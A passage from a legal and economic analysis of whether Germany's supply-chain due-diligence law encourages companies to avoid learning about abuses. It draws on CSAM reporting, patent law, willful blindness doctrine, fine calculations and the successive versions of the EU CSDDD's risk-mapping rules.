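Under American law, an online service must report images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, only once it has actual knowledge of them. The same section of the federal criminal code expressly does not require the service to monitor its users or search for the material. This limit has a constitutional reason. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents, who generally need a warrant, and the evidence could become unusable at trial.

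Some of the largest services send many reports, which we would not expect if a duty to report discouraged searching. The Center received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta, sent more than 30 million of them, Google sent about 1.5 million, and Apple sent 267.

Apple has far more than 267 customers who store abuse images, so the gap between its reports and Meta's must come mainly from how the companies operate. Meta automatically checks uploaded pictures against a database of known abuse images. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021 for photos that customers store online, but dropped it after privacy experts protested. The number of reports is still a bad measure of avoidance, because Apple does not run a social network on which people post pictures to strangers, and it encrypts messages so that it cannot read them. Encryption protects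 customers from criminals and governments, but it also prevents the company from learning what it would have to report. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of reports how much each of these effects influenced a company's decision to encrypt.

Meta's 30 million reports count against the general claim that a knowledge trigger makes companies look away. They still fit the economic model, because the duty that follows discovery is cheap. The company can automate most of a report, it usually removes the image and closes the account, and the law protects it against most lawsuits over the reporting. A social network that doesn't look could also lose advertisers and users. A supermarket that discovers unpaid wages on a farm has to spend far more to deal with them, and its customers are much less likely to notice if it never finds out.

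### Patents that engineers avoid reading

Some large companies avoid learning about patents on the advice of their lawyers. In the United States, a company that uses a patented invention without permission is liable even if it had never heard of the patent. A court can raise the damages to as much as three times the loss, but generally does so only if the infringement was willful, which requires that the company knew of the patent. An engineer who reads a competitor's patents may therefore make a later lawsuit more expensive for the company.

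*To Promote Innovation* (2003), the US Federal Trade Commission's report on its patent hearings, reports that some participants said they did not read competitors' patents because they feared triple damages for willful infringement. The Commission thought this harmful because patents are published so that others can learn from them. It proposed that courts find willfulness only if the patent holder had sent a written warning or the infringer had deliberately copied the invention. Courts have since changed the test more than once. The Supreme Court's decision in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016) made higher damages easier to obtain, but what the infringer knew at the time remains central.

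This is the closest parallel to the supermarket and its lawyer, because the participants themselves gave the legal penalty as the reason for their ignorance. But this evidence is testimony, and the hearings could not show how many companies had such a policy or whether their engineers followed it. Companies also have reasons besides fear of damages to leave patents unread. A smartphone may use thousands of patented inventions, and checking them all would cost more than most manufacturers would want to spend, even if knowing about the patents carried no legal penalty.

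Patent law also punishes knowledge less than a duty triggered only by knowledge would. A manufacturer that infringes a patent without ever looking for it still owes ordinary damages and avoids only the surcharge. If the surcharge alone was enough to change behaviour, a rule under which ignorance removes the whole duty could well have a stronger effect. The comparison is imperfect, because a patent holder usually finds out about the infringement and sues, while an orange picker may never learn which supermarket sells the fruit.

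### What German companies do

The most direct evidence on the LkSG is still Schönfelder's account of companies that try not to acquire substantiated knowledge. He advises companies, so he is well placed to see such behaviour, and practitioners from Germany, France, Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands commented on his paper. But his account is not based on a survey, and he does not say how he distinguished avoidance from ordinary cost saving.

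It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is deliberately avoiding knowledge. A company may send many of its direct suppliers the same questionnaire because it does not want to learn about the farms further up the supply chain, or because the yearly analysis covers only direct suppliers and questionnaires cost little. The result is the same in both cases, and only someone involved in the decision would know the reason.

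*The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026), published by the development organisations Germanwatch and Misereor, gives a more favourable picture of the companies. Drawing on 21 interviews with people from trade unions, associations, companies and civil society, Schufft reports that many companies seriously assessed human rights risks for the first time because of the Act. An expert from a network of companies said that businesses had begun visiting production sites and had discovered that the answers to their old questionnaires "often had little to do with reality".

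Some large companies do look for problems in their supply chains and act on what they find. One car parts supplier found during its risk analysis that Nepalese temporary workers had paid recruitment fees. It reimbursed them, negotiated a new contract with the agency that forbade such fees, and interviewed the next group of workers before and after their flight. Several energy companies went further down the chain and examined the mining of bauxite, the raw material for aluminium, in Guinea. They worked through a joint industry dialogue, which spreads the cost so that a company that investigates does not have to pay alone.

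The same expert said that before the Act, many large companies had no central record of where their goods and services came from. The trigger did not yet exist, so it cannot have caused that ignorance. Companies may know little about farms because nobody in the purchasing department ever needed the information, and in that case the trigger gives them no reason to change.

The study also describes how trade unions in Ecuador and Costa Rica, supported by Oxfam and a European legal organisation, complained to four German supermarket chains about conditions on banana plantations. Two chains entered negotiations, and one supplier made payments to workers it had underpaid. Two of the four have refused to develop effective measures with the workers, and the Ecuadorian union has complained to BAFA. The supermarkets would have learned of the problems before long even if they had not looked, but these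 plantations had unions with international partners. A study that collects cases from unions and aid organisations will miss farms from which no complaint arrives.

Schufft does not present the examples as a complete assessment, and the two publishers support the law. The study also cites figures from the consulting firm Systain, which evaluated the reports companies had to file. Almost half of the companies had identified no risks in their own business or at their direct suppliers. More than 80 per cent had found no violations at direct suppliers, which the study calls "not a credible result" given the known problems in many industries.

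These figures concern the part of the supply chain where the Act has no knowledge trigger, so the trigger cannot explain them. They suggest that a duty to look does not completely remove the incentive to avoid knowledge. A company that must analyse the packing house still has to pay for preventive measures if it finds a risk there, and it can keep that cost down by asking questions to which the packing house will answer no. A third of the companies relied mainly on automated software for their analysis, which may be a sensible way to sort thousands of suppliers or a way to find as little as possible.

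Neither Schönfelder nor Schufft counts the companies that have examined an indirect supplier, or those that decided against it.

### Norway, where ignorance does not remove the duty

Norway's Transparency Act of 2021 requires companies to carry out risk-based due diligence across their whole supply chain, even if nobody has warned them of a problem. It covers about 9,000 companies, many of them small or medium-sized. Anyone may also write to a covered company and ask how it deals with harm to workers, so a company that has never looked for such harm may have to admit it.

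The consulting firm KPMG reviewed the Act's effects in 2024. Schönfelder, who summarises the review and adds interviews with three Norwegian experts, reports that a great majority of businesses support the risk-based approach and think it feasible. Most companies find the requirements clear. Smaller companies are under more pressure than larger ones but do not describe themselves as overwhelmed. Judging by the companies' own views, a duty without a trigger is workable, contrary to the objection that it would not be.

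Companies' opinions about a law are weaker evidence about avoidance. They do not show how many companies discovered abuses at distant suppliers, and a company may welcome a flexible duty because it can fulfil it cheaply. Norwegian companies also sent out too many questionnaires at first, to sub-suppliers as well as direct suppliers, so the flood of questionnaires in Germany cannot be due only to the knowledge trigger or the focus on direct suppliers. Some of it probably reflects uncertainty about how much due diligence is enough, and KPMG called for guidance on that point.

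A convincing comparison would match similar companies in Norway and Germany and count what they found beyond their contractual partners. Even then, it would be hard to attribute a difference to the knowledge trigger alone, because companies in the two countries differ in size, industry and press attention.

### How far this supports the argument for large companies

Large regulated companies have lawyers who can explain the consequences of a discovery, which makes deliberate avoidance easier for them than for a student in a laboratory experiment. The patent testimony suggests that some companies take such advice. But large companies are also more visible, and nearly half of the companies that filed under the American mineral rule carried out due diligence without having reported a possible link to the region the rule covers. Meta also searches for material it could lawfully leave undiscovered.

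In the mineral and online cases, however, the company mainly has to file a report after a discovery, whereas under the LkSG it may have to change its purchasing, pay for controls or press a supplier to compensate workers. The evidence therefore supports the argument best for companies that would have to spend a lot on a problem and are unlikely to hear of it from anyone else. A little-known manufacturer with distant suppliers fits that description better than a supermarket chain that unions and aid organisations already watch. The evidence makes it plausible that companies commonly respond to section 9(3) by avoiding knowledge, but gives no basis for estimating how common this is.

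The annual reports under the LkSG could help show whether the knowledge trigger has had the effect its critics describe. Researchers could compare what companies say in them about indirect suppliers with what unions, journalists and courts have documented in the same industries. Systain's figures came from these reports. The German government's bill would abolish the reports, which are the best source on this question.

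## Willful blindness and the "should have known" standard

How the law treats a person who did not know something depends on why he did not know it. By about 1860, English courts were dealing with people who avoided learning the facts, because many statutes punished only those who acted knowingly.

Suppose nobody at the supermarket knows that the orange farmer is withholding wages. This ignorance is innocent if the staff had no reason to suspect him and a careful company would not have known either. It is negligent if a careful company would have noticed, for example if the buyer who measures the oranges' sugar content walks past a notice in which the pickers demand their pay and does not bother to read it. Willful blindness requires someone to suspect the fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. A purchasing manager is willfully blind if he has heard that the farmer does not pay and cancels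 the buyer's next visit to avoid hearing more.

Innocence, negligence and willful blindness depend on what people thought and did, whereas constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because it should have known. Under a statute that accepts constructive knowledge, the buyer's negligence can be enough to give the supermarket the duties of a company that knows. If the statute requires actual knowledge, negligence is not enough, and only the manager's conduct can count, because a court can treat his willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge.

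### A secret compartment and a copied fryer

The leading American case on willful blindness is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In Tijuana, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, and to pay them $100 to drive a car back across the border. Jewell drove the car back alone, with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he had not known about the drugs, but there was also evidence that he knew of the compartment, had a good idea of what was in it, and avoided checking so that he could deny responsibility if caught.

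The statute applied only to people who "knowingly" imported or possessed drugs. The trial judge nevertheless allowed the jury to convict Jewell if his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth, and nine of the thirteen appeal judges agreed. They argued that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things of which they are not absolutely certain. Many couriers can truthfully testify that they do not know what they are carrying, and the judges also had no doubt that drug traffickers "would make the most of it" if that were a defence.

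Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. He imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico, and who chooses to take it home without learning what is inside. The child is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The trial judge had not told the jury about this condition, and Kennedy feared that jurors might convict Jewell merely because a reasonable man would have inspected the car. Under the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, the defendant must have been aware of a high probability and have deliberately avoided the truth. The jury may not find knowledge if he was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish".

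The US Supreme Court's test for willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil lawsuit about deep fryers. The French company SEB held an American patent on a fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, an appliance maker in Hong Kong, wanted to supply fryers to SEB's American competitor Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers.

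SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing its customers to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge of the infringement. A lower court had found it sufficient that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court required more, holding that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of one but did not. Pentalpha still lost, because the judges could think of no reason for its silence towards the lawyer except to let it plead ignorance later.

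Simons (2022) criticises the court for glossing over differences between American versions of the doctrine. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute, does not require proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth; awareness of a high probability is enough, unless he actually believes the opposite. A manager who strongly suspects the farmer and does nothing would therefore have knowledge under the Code. The result under *Global-Tech* is doubtful, because the court faulted the lower court's test for not requiring active efforts to avoid the truth, and a manager who cancels a planned visit is in a weaker position than one who never planned any.

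### Whether the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know

In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) examines the usual justification for the doctrine, that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge, which he calls the equal culpability thesis. He imagines the head of a car company who suspects that his managers are falsifying emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to put the money into the new headquarters and never raise the subject again. It is hard to see why he should fare better than an executive who made the same decisions and knew about the fraud.

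Equating willful blindness with knowledge is less convincing for people who have a good reason not to know. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems eager to confess. Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in court is as culpable as one who knowingly helps him lie. He thought the answer might depend on the lawyer's reasons, and that legislators should decide such questions.

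Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, proposes a general rule that avoiding knowledge is culpable when the decision to avoid it is unjustified. The drug courier is therefore culpable, but the defence lawyer is not. Under this rule, a supermarket is justified in not inspecting the orange farm if the same €20,000 will pay for an inspection where it expects worse abuses, but not if it merely wants to avoid paying for what the inspector might find.

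*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) makes motive part of the definition of willful blindness. A person is willfully blind if he has good reason to suspect something, could find out by quick and ordinary means, and stays ignorant in order to have a defence if accused. Failing to check out of laziness is not enough. A manager who avoids the farm only to save the price of the inspection is therefore not willfully blind either. He comes closer if he also wants to avoid the average €80,000 cost of acting on hidden abuses, although he would then be avoiding a duty rather than blame.

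Husak and Callender also show that a willfully blind person may not believe the fact in question. Suppose a stranger pays three tourists to carry one suitcase each and assures them that two of the three are empty. Each tourist puts the chance that his own suitcase contains drugs at one in three at most, so he believes it contains none. Husak and Callender still regard all three as willfully blind. If they are right, courts convict some people of acting knowingly when they did not know, which conflicts with the principle that courts may punish only what a statute forbids. Kennedy raised a similar objection in both of his dissents.

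Sarch agrees that willful blindness is not knowledge, but he thinks courts may sometimes treat the two alike. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he rejects the broadest version of the thesis that the two are equally culpable, along with the versions proposed by Husak, Luban and Hellman, and bases his own on a duty of reasonable investigation. On this view, Jewell ran the risk of smuggling drugs and also failed to inform himself about a risk he was creating. Together these wrongs can be as bad as smuggling knowingly, if the failure to investigate was serious enough.

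The dispute over willful blindness is about when a state may convict someone of a crime that requires knowledge, so its outcome does not affect the duties in section 9(3) of the LkSG. A legislature that only wants a company to analyse the risks at a farm can impose that duty on a weak suspicion, or on none, without having to show that the company is as culpable as one that knew.

### Companies that never have a suspicion

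Willful blindness, as criminal courts define it, requires that someone suspect the truth, and a well-advised company can make such a suspicion unlikely. Suppose the supermarket buys from the packing house and audits it but never asks about farms. No manager cancels a visit to the orange farm or turns down an investigation, because nobody has proposed either. Nobody at the supermarket is willfully blind to the withheld wages, although their ignorance saves the company as much money as willful blindness would.

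The purchasing director may still know that fruit farms in general have a bad reputation, and even that one in ten abuses its workers, as in the worked example. That is not a high probability for any single farm. But if the supermarket buys from fifty such farms, and abuses on one are independent of abuses on the others, the probability that at least one abuses its workers is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. He is then practically certain that some of his pickers are suffering, but he does not suspect any particular farm. The Supreme Court did not discuss how specific the suspected fact must be, so it is unclear whether he meets its first condition. The engineers who read no patents are in a similar position, since they may be sure that a smartphone infringes some patent without suspecting any particular one.

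Sarch (2017) points out in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that the willful blindness doctrine covers conscious efforts to remain ignorant, but not lawyers and accountants who recklessly let their ignorance of a client's fraud continue. He proposes that such repeated recklessness should be able to substitute for knowledge. In his book, he also argues that a court may treat a corporation as knowing what its employees culpably kept from one another. That would cover a supermarket whose managers forbid staff to pass on complaints about farms.

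But Sarch does not extend this treatment to plain negligence. If a host should realise that the salad dressing may contain seafood, but serves it to an allergic guest without checking, the host may deserve moral criticism. Sarch doubts, though, that the law should treat the host as if they knew. A supermarket that has never thought about the farm is at most negligent in the same way. To cover it, legislators need a standard based on what the company should have known.

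### What a German company should notice

According to CSR in Deutschland, the threshold for "substantiated knowledge" is lower than the German term suggests, and much of the knowledge is constructive. An indication must be more than an opinion or a rumour, but it need only contain a "verifiable nugget of fact". A message that the pickers on a certain farm did not receive their wages for May would qualify because somebody can check it, but a remark that farmers in the region are all crooks would not.

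The message must have reached the company's sphere of control, so that staff can readily notice it, but nobody at the supermarket needs to have read it. Reports made through the complaints procedure count, as do the handouts that BAFA publishes under the Act, which the company's human rights officer ought to read. Newspaper articles, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and notices on the internet count if the whole industry knows about them or if someone has passed them on to the company. The government also considers a company more likely to have substantiated knowledge of a case the more widely an industry database or list has spread it.

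A likelihood of violation below 50 per cent is enough, so the three tourists would all have substantiated knowledge about their suitcases if the same rule applied to them. The information need not identify a particular supplier, as long as the company can locate the risk in its own supply chain with reasonable effort, using methods its industry recognises. The more specific the suspicion, the more effort the company must make.

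In doubtful cases, according to CSR in Deutschland, a company has substantiated knowledge if an imaginary employee with average experience would consider a violation possible. This employee is responsible for due diligence in a company that organises its risk management as the Act requires. A supermarket therefore gains nothing by leaving the post unfilled or by hiring someone who does not read incoming mail. But the official explanation does not require a company to search for information that has not reached it.

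### How much public information meets the test

*Beyond tier 1* (Blankenbach and Wilks, 2024) examines how much usable information about German supply chains is already public. Blankenbach and Wilks work for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports of abuse linked to companies. For 2020 and 2021, before the LkSG applied, the Centre's database contained 285 allegations against 129 companies headquartered in Germany, mostly from media and NGO reports.

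| Where the alleged abuse happened | Allegations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own operations | about 43 | 15% |
| Direct suppliers | about 48 | 17% |
| Indirect suppliers | 29 | 10% |
| Supplier, stage of the chain not specified | 61 | 21% |
| Downstream, after the product or service had left the company | 104 | 37% |

The Act does not cover downstream risks. In the 90 cases that concerned indirect suppliers or an unspecified stage, 43 per cent of the allegations named individual suppliers, and 53 per cent gave both the country or region and the right at stake. Only three cases rested solely on the poor record of a country or region. In one report, the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation found abuses on five orange farms in South Africa that supply German supermarkets through packing houses, so it had already done most of the investigation such a supermarket would need.

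Blankenbach and Wilks believe that companies can be expected to have substantiated knowledge in all these cases. Their view is convincing where a report names a farm, or a region and a specific abuse, because the imaginary employee then has something to follow up. It is also defensible for the three vaguest cases, since CSR in Deutschland lists reports of poor human rights conditions in a production region among the possible indications.

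However, the database cannot show how often a company can safely remain ignorant. It contains only abuses that somebody discovered and connected with a German company, which Blankenbach and Wilks call the tip of the iceberg. Even if the Act covered all 129 companies, they would make up only about 2.5 per cent of the roughly 5,200 that had to report under it. The study counts warnings but not the total number of abuses, so it gives no value for q in the worked example, the chance that an existing abuse leads to a warning.

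The study also provides little support for its claim that risks are often higher beyond direct suppliers. More allegations explicitly concerned direct suppliers than indirect ones, and the 61 unspecified cases could belong to either group. The claim may well be true, since abuses on distant farms are harder to discover and to trace to a German company, but it depends on cases missing from the database.

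### Four doubtful cases

Suppose an NGO publishes a report on unpaid wages on the fruit farms of one Spanish province and names no farm. If the report is well known in the trade, or somebody has sent it to the supermarket, the supermarket must find out whether its oranges come from that province. Asking the packing house is clearly a reasonable effort. If the oranges do come from there, the supermarket must carry out a risk analysis that covers those farms, starting with the most serious risks. A signed statement from the packing house that its growers pay their workers is not enough, because written assurances alone do not fulfil the duties. If the supermarket makes a serious attempt to find out but the packing house refuses to name its growers, the supermarket has probably complied, since the Act requires effort, not success. If the report appeared only on the Spanish website of a small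 local group and nobody in the trade has heard of it, the supermarket has no substantiated knowledge, even though a short search might have found it.

A trade union may also send its report about the farm to the wrong address, such as the supermarket's Spanish subsidiary, where the email lies unread in the inbox of somebody who has left. The American test for willful blindness is not met, because nobody suspected anything. Under the official German reading, the message has reached the parent's sphere of control if the parent has a decisive influence on the subsidiary, since the Act then treats the subsidiary as part of the parent's own business. CSR in Deutschland adds that knowledge within a group is aggregated and that companies must process information efficiently. The parent therefore has substantiated knowledge, at the latest when a well-organised company would have opened the email.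 If the parent has only a minority stake and no decisive influence, it probably lacks that knowledge, because it cannot order the subsidiary to forward its mail.

An audit contract is harder to judge. The supermarket hires an auditor for the packing house under a contract that bars him from visiting farms or reporting on them. This is lawful as long as no indication of a problem at the farms has reached the supermarket, because the yearly analysis covers only direct suppliers and the auditor cannot pass on what he never saw. But if a picker had complained before the supermarket signed the contract, the complaint alone would give it substantiated knowledge, regardless of the contract's terms. An American court might compare the clause with Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer. The case is hardest when no complaint has arrived, but the auditor sees pickers sleeping in the packing house's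 yard and, as agreed, leaves this out of his report. The official explanation refers to the general principles for attributing knowledge but does not specify whether they cover an outside auditor. The supermarket should have to answer for what he saw, since it could otherwise decide by contract what it is able to know, but a court might find that the information never reached the company.

Finally, a supermarket that buys directly from the farm might insert a trader between them to escape the yearly analysis. Section 5(1) forbids this whatever the supermarket knows, but BAFA would have to show the improper purpose. A trader who sorts and stores fruit from forty farms has an obvious commercial function, while a trader with no staff, set up by the supermarket's own purchasing manager just before the Act took effect, does not. Deliveries that still go straight from the farm to the supermarket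 prove little, because only the contract counts. The supermarket would also still have its earlier analyses on file, and any indications in them would count. But a supermarket that has always bought through traders also avoids the yearly analysis, and it has not evaded the rule.

### How large a fine would have to be

Constructive knowledge affects a company's choices only if the company loses something by ignoring what it should have known. In the worked example, looking costs the supermarket €120,000 on average and not looking costs €20,000. If BAFA imposed a fine, F, with a probability of 0.3 whenever there was an abuse on the farm and the supermarket had not looked, the expected cost of not looking would rise to €20,000 + 0.1 × 0.3 × F. This exceeds €120,000 only if F is above about €3.33 million, which is more than three times the cost of the measures on the farm.

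The fine needed to make looking worthwhile depends on how likely the fine is. If BAFA learns about abuses only from the same newspapers and complaints as the supermarket, the probability of a fine cannot exceed 0.2, and the fine must be above €5 million. With a probability of 0.01, it must be above €100 million. If no indication about the farm has reached the supermarket, BAFA may not impose a fine at all, because the imaginary employee would have suspected nothing, and the incentive to look is as weak as it was without constructive knowledge. BAFA may also impose a single fine for all of a company's failures. A supermarket that ignores fifty farms saves €5 million and has about a 78 per cent chance of paying at least once, so the single fine would have to exceed about €6.4 million. The government's 2025 bill would remove the threat of a fine for a missing risk analysis.

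Fines also do not ensure that a company looks carefully. An inspector who misses half of all abuses costs the supermarket €80,000 on average, €40,000 less than a better inspector, because it has to pay for fewer measures. If BAFA accepts any inspection as sufficient, a fine of just over €2 million will make the supermarket send the worse inspector, but even a much higher fine will not make it send the better one.

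In criminal law, Hamdani (2007), in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, similarly argues that people will inform themselves despite a knowledge requirement if ignorance has serious enough drawbacks for other reasons. Strict liability is especially useful where ignorance has almost no drawbacks, and the essay uses this to explain why the law may punish the sale of alcohol to a minor whatever the seller believed about the buyer's age. The supermarket's ignorance hurts it least when the supplier is a distant farm that no journalist or union is watching, and constructive knowledge does not help there.

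### Hindsight and circularity

The question of what a company should have known usually arises after something has gone wrong. By then, an official knows that the farmer withheld wages, and a short item in a trade newsletter from two years earlier looks like a clear warning. BAFA must disregard such hindsight, but the low threshold makes this difficult. An official can sensibly ask whether an abuse seemed probable two years ago, but once it has happened, it is much harder to deny that it seemed possible. The "verifiable nugget of fact" provides some protection, because the official has to identify a piece of information and show when it reached the company. A company can protect itself further by recording each warning and its reasons for dismissing it, although company lawyers worried about this kind of document before the UN principles existed.

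The low threshold could also make the trigger meaningless. If one fruit farm in ten abuses its workers, a violation is possible on every one of them. CSR in Deutschland lists a supplier's membership in a high-risk sector among the possible indications. If this were enough on its own, section 9(3) would apply to the orange farm from the first day, and most of the incentive not to look would disappear in notorious sectors. But a valve manufacturer whose raw materials come from an industry nobody has studied would still have no reason to expect a problem.

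For such a company, the standard is circular. In his dissent in *Jewell*, Kennedy described constructive knowledge as what some courts impute to a person who "simply fails to discharge a duty to inform himself". On this description, a company should have known something only if it had a duty to find it out. The Act creates such a duty for the packing house by requiring a yearly analysis. For the farm, the duty to look begins only with knowledge, and the company's constructive knowledge is what it would have known if it had fulfilled its duties. A supermarket that fulfilled them all might never have looked at the farm, in which case it would have known nothing and so has no duty to look.

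Other duties in the Act partly break this circle. A company must run a complaints procedure and process information efficiently. According to CSR in Deutschland, it should also start its risk analysis with an overview of its purchasing and supply relationships, for instance by raw material or country of origin. The imaginary employee would therefore know that the supermarket sells oranges from Spanish farms, and what people in the trade know about such farms.

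What the trade knows depends partly on the companies in it. If several supermarkets inspect their growers and share the results, the imaginary employee knows a lot. If none do, he knows as little as the real employees, and the recognised methods for tracing a risk remain crude. A company may hesitate to join an initiative that collects cases, because the more widely the initiative circulates a case, the more likely the government is to assume the company knew about it. Newspapers and unions limit this effect, but in an industry they ignore, the standard can stay low without any agreement between companies, because each has the same reason not to look.

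A "should have known" standard can avoid circularity by resting on a separate duty to identify harm. The CSDDD, for example, refers to harms that "have been or should have been identified" and requires companies to identify the harms they cause or are linked to. An authority can therefore check whether a company did what that duty required.

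## Duties to map risks before any warning arrives

A legislator can also require companies to look for risks before anyone warns them. Under such a rule, a supermarket that never examines its orange growers breaks the law even if all of them pay their pickers on time, and it cannot use the absence of complaints as a defense. Its competitors have the same duty, so looking no longer puts a company at a cost disadvantage.

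The duty also provides a standard for judging whether a company should have found a problem, which the German rule lacks for indirect suppliers. If the farmer withheld wages and the supermarket never noticed, an authority can ask whether a competent survey would have marked Spanish fruit farms as high-risk, and whether a closer look at those farms would have revealed the unpaid wages.

The EU chose this design for the CSDDD. In the consolidated 2024 text (European Union, 2025), Article 8 requires companies to look for harms, and Article 10 requires them to prevent those they found or should have found. No company has had to comply yet, but France has required large companies to draw up a risk map since 2017, and its courts have begun to rule on how good the map must be.

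### The fine for not mapping

In the worked example, a fine under the "should have known" standard had to exceed €3.33 million because an authority could impose it only if there was an abuse to know about. A fine for failing to map and assess the risk applies whether or not the farmer withheld anything. With the same probability of 0.3, a fine of F raises the expected cost of not looking from €20,000 to €20,000 + 0.3 × F, which exceeds the €120,000 cost of looking once F is above about €333,000.

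The fine for not mapping can be ten times smaller than the fine for an overlooked abuse because only one farm in ten abuses its workers (p = 0.1). A supermarket that ignores one of the other nine farms can be fined for not mapping it, but not for overlooking abuse. The difference grows as abuse becomes rarer. If one farm in a hundred abused its workers, a fine for not mapping would have to be at least about €93,000 to work, and a fine for an overlooked abuse at least about €9.3 million.

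An authority can detect a missing risk map more easily than a hidden abuse, because it can write to the company and ask for the map instead of waiting for a news report or a complaint. If it checked nine companies out of ten, a fine of about €111,000 would be enough to deter companies from skipping the map.

These figures are for a single farm. A supermarket that ignores fifty such farms saves €5 million, and the authority would probably fine it only once for having no map. If the probability of a check is 0.3, that fine would have to exceed €16.7 million to deter the supermarket. A single fine under the "should have known" standard would need to be only €6.4 million, because the authority could discover an abuse at any of the fifty farms but has only one chance to find that the map is missing. If the authority checked nine companies out of ten, the necessary fine for having no map would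 fall to about €5.6 million. Fines of this size are possible, since the EU now caps them at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for the smallest company the CSDDD covers.

A bigger problem is that the supermarket can avoid the fine with a bad map. If the map marks no farms as risky, the supermarket has no reason to inspect any, and it still saves €100,000 per farm. The duty to map therefore replaces the incentive not to look with an incentive to look carelessly. How much this helps depends on what the law requires of a map and whether anyone checks it.

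### Three versions of Article 8

The EU has given three answers to that question in two years. Article 8(2) of the 2024 text required companies to map their own operations, those of their subsidiaries and those of their business partners, to find the general areas where harm was most likely and most severe. They then had to assess those areas in depth. The duty covered suppliers that had no contract with the company, because "business partner" includes indirect partners, and it reached back to the extraction of raw materials. Downstream, it covered only distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf.

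A supermarket could have begun by listing products, countries and stages of production. It would probably have marked fruit picking by seasonal workers as a risk and then examined the farms. Where several partners could supply the same information, it had to give priority to asking the one where harm was most likely, which would have been the farm rather than the packing house. If it could not deal with every problem at once, it had to rank them by severity and likelihood. *Only half thrown under the bus*, a piece by legal experts for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, notes that these criteria do not include a company's influence over a supplier, which counts under the LkSG. The supermarket therefore could not have used its lack of a contract with the farm as a reason to put the farm last.

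In February 2025, before any member state had to apply these rules, the European Commission proposed to narrow them. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) kept the mapping of the whole chain but generally limited the in-depth assessment to direct partners. Gibson Dunn's *Omnibus simplification package proposed by EU Commission*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission expressly referred to the German Act as an example. A company would have had to assess an indirect partner in depth only if it had "plausible information" about harm there, or if it had inserted a middleman without economic reason.

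The proposal defined plausible information as objective information that allows a company to conclude that it is reasonably likely to be true. Its examples were complaints, credible media or NGO reports, recent incidents and recurring problems at certain locations. It is unclear whether the company's own risk map would have counted. If it did, a supermarket whose map showed that fruit farms were the riskiest part of its chain would have had to assess the farms, and the restriction would have had little effect in notorious industries. If it did not, the supermarket could have recorded the farms as its worst risk and then lawfully examined only the packing house.

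The European Commission acknowledged that companies' duties to "pro-actively identify such impacts will be reduced". Its staff warned that the main risks usually arise higher up the supply chain, for instance where raw materials come from. Besides the reliance on media reports that Schönfelder cites, they expected companies without specific information about distant suppliers to depend more on contract clauses that direct suppliers pass on to their own suppliers. That could increase the burden on the small European firms the proposal was supposed to relieve. The Commission prepared no full impact assessment because it considered the matter too urgent.

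Parliament and Council rejected the proposed restriction to direct partners when they agreed on a final text in December 2025. Shift, a non-profit that works on the UN principles, called this significant because the Commission, the Council and the Parliament's own rapporteur had all initially favoured the restriction. The agreed text is *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus I Directive. Under the new Article 8(2)(a), companies must "carry out a scoping exercise, based solely on reasonably available information", across the whole chain to find the general areas where harm is "most likely to occur and to be most severe". Point (b) requires an in-depth assessment in those areas, however far along the chain they are.

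A new paragraph 2a sets three rules for that assessment:

- A company may ask a business partner for information only where it is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask "only when the information cannot reasonably be obtained by other means".
- Where several partners could provide the information, the company gives priority, where reasonable, to asking those where harm is most likely.
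- Where harm is "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas, the company may give priority to the areas that involve direct partners.

| | 2024 CSDDD | Commission proposal, 2025 | Omnibus I Directive, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | Mapping of the whole chain | Mapping of the whole chain | Scoping of the whole chain from reasonably available information |
| In-depth assessment | Where harm is most likely and most severe | Direct partners; others only with plausible information or after evasion | Where harm is most likely and most severe; direct partners may come first in a tie |
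| Questions to suppliers | Ask where harm is most likely | Standard limits for small and mid-sized suppliers, with exceptions | Only if necessary; below 5,000 employees, only if other means fail |
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Unchanged | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |

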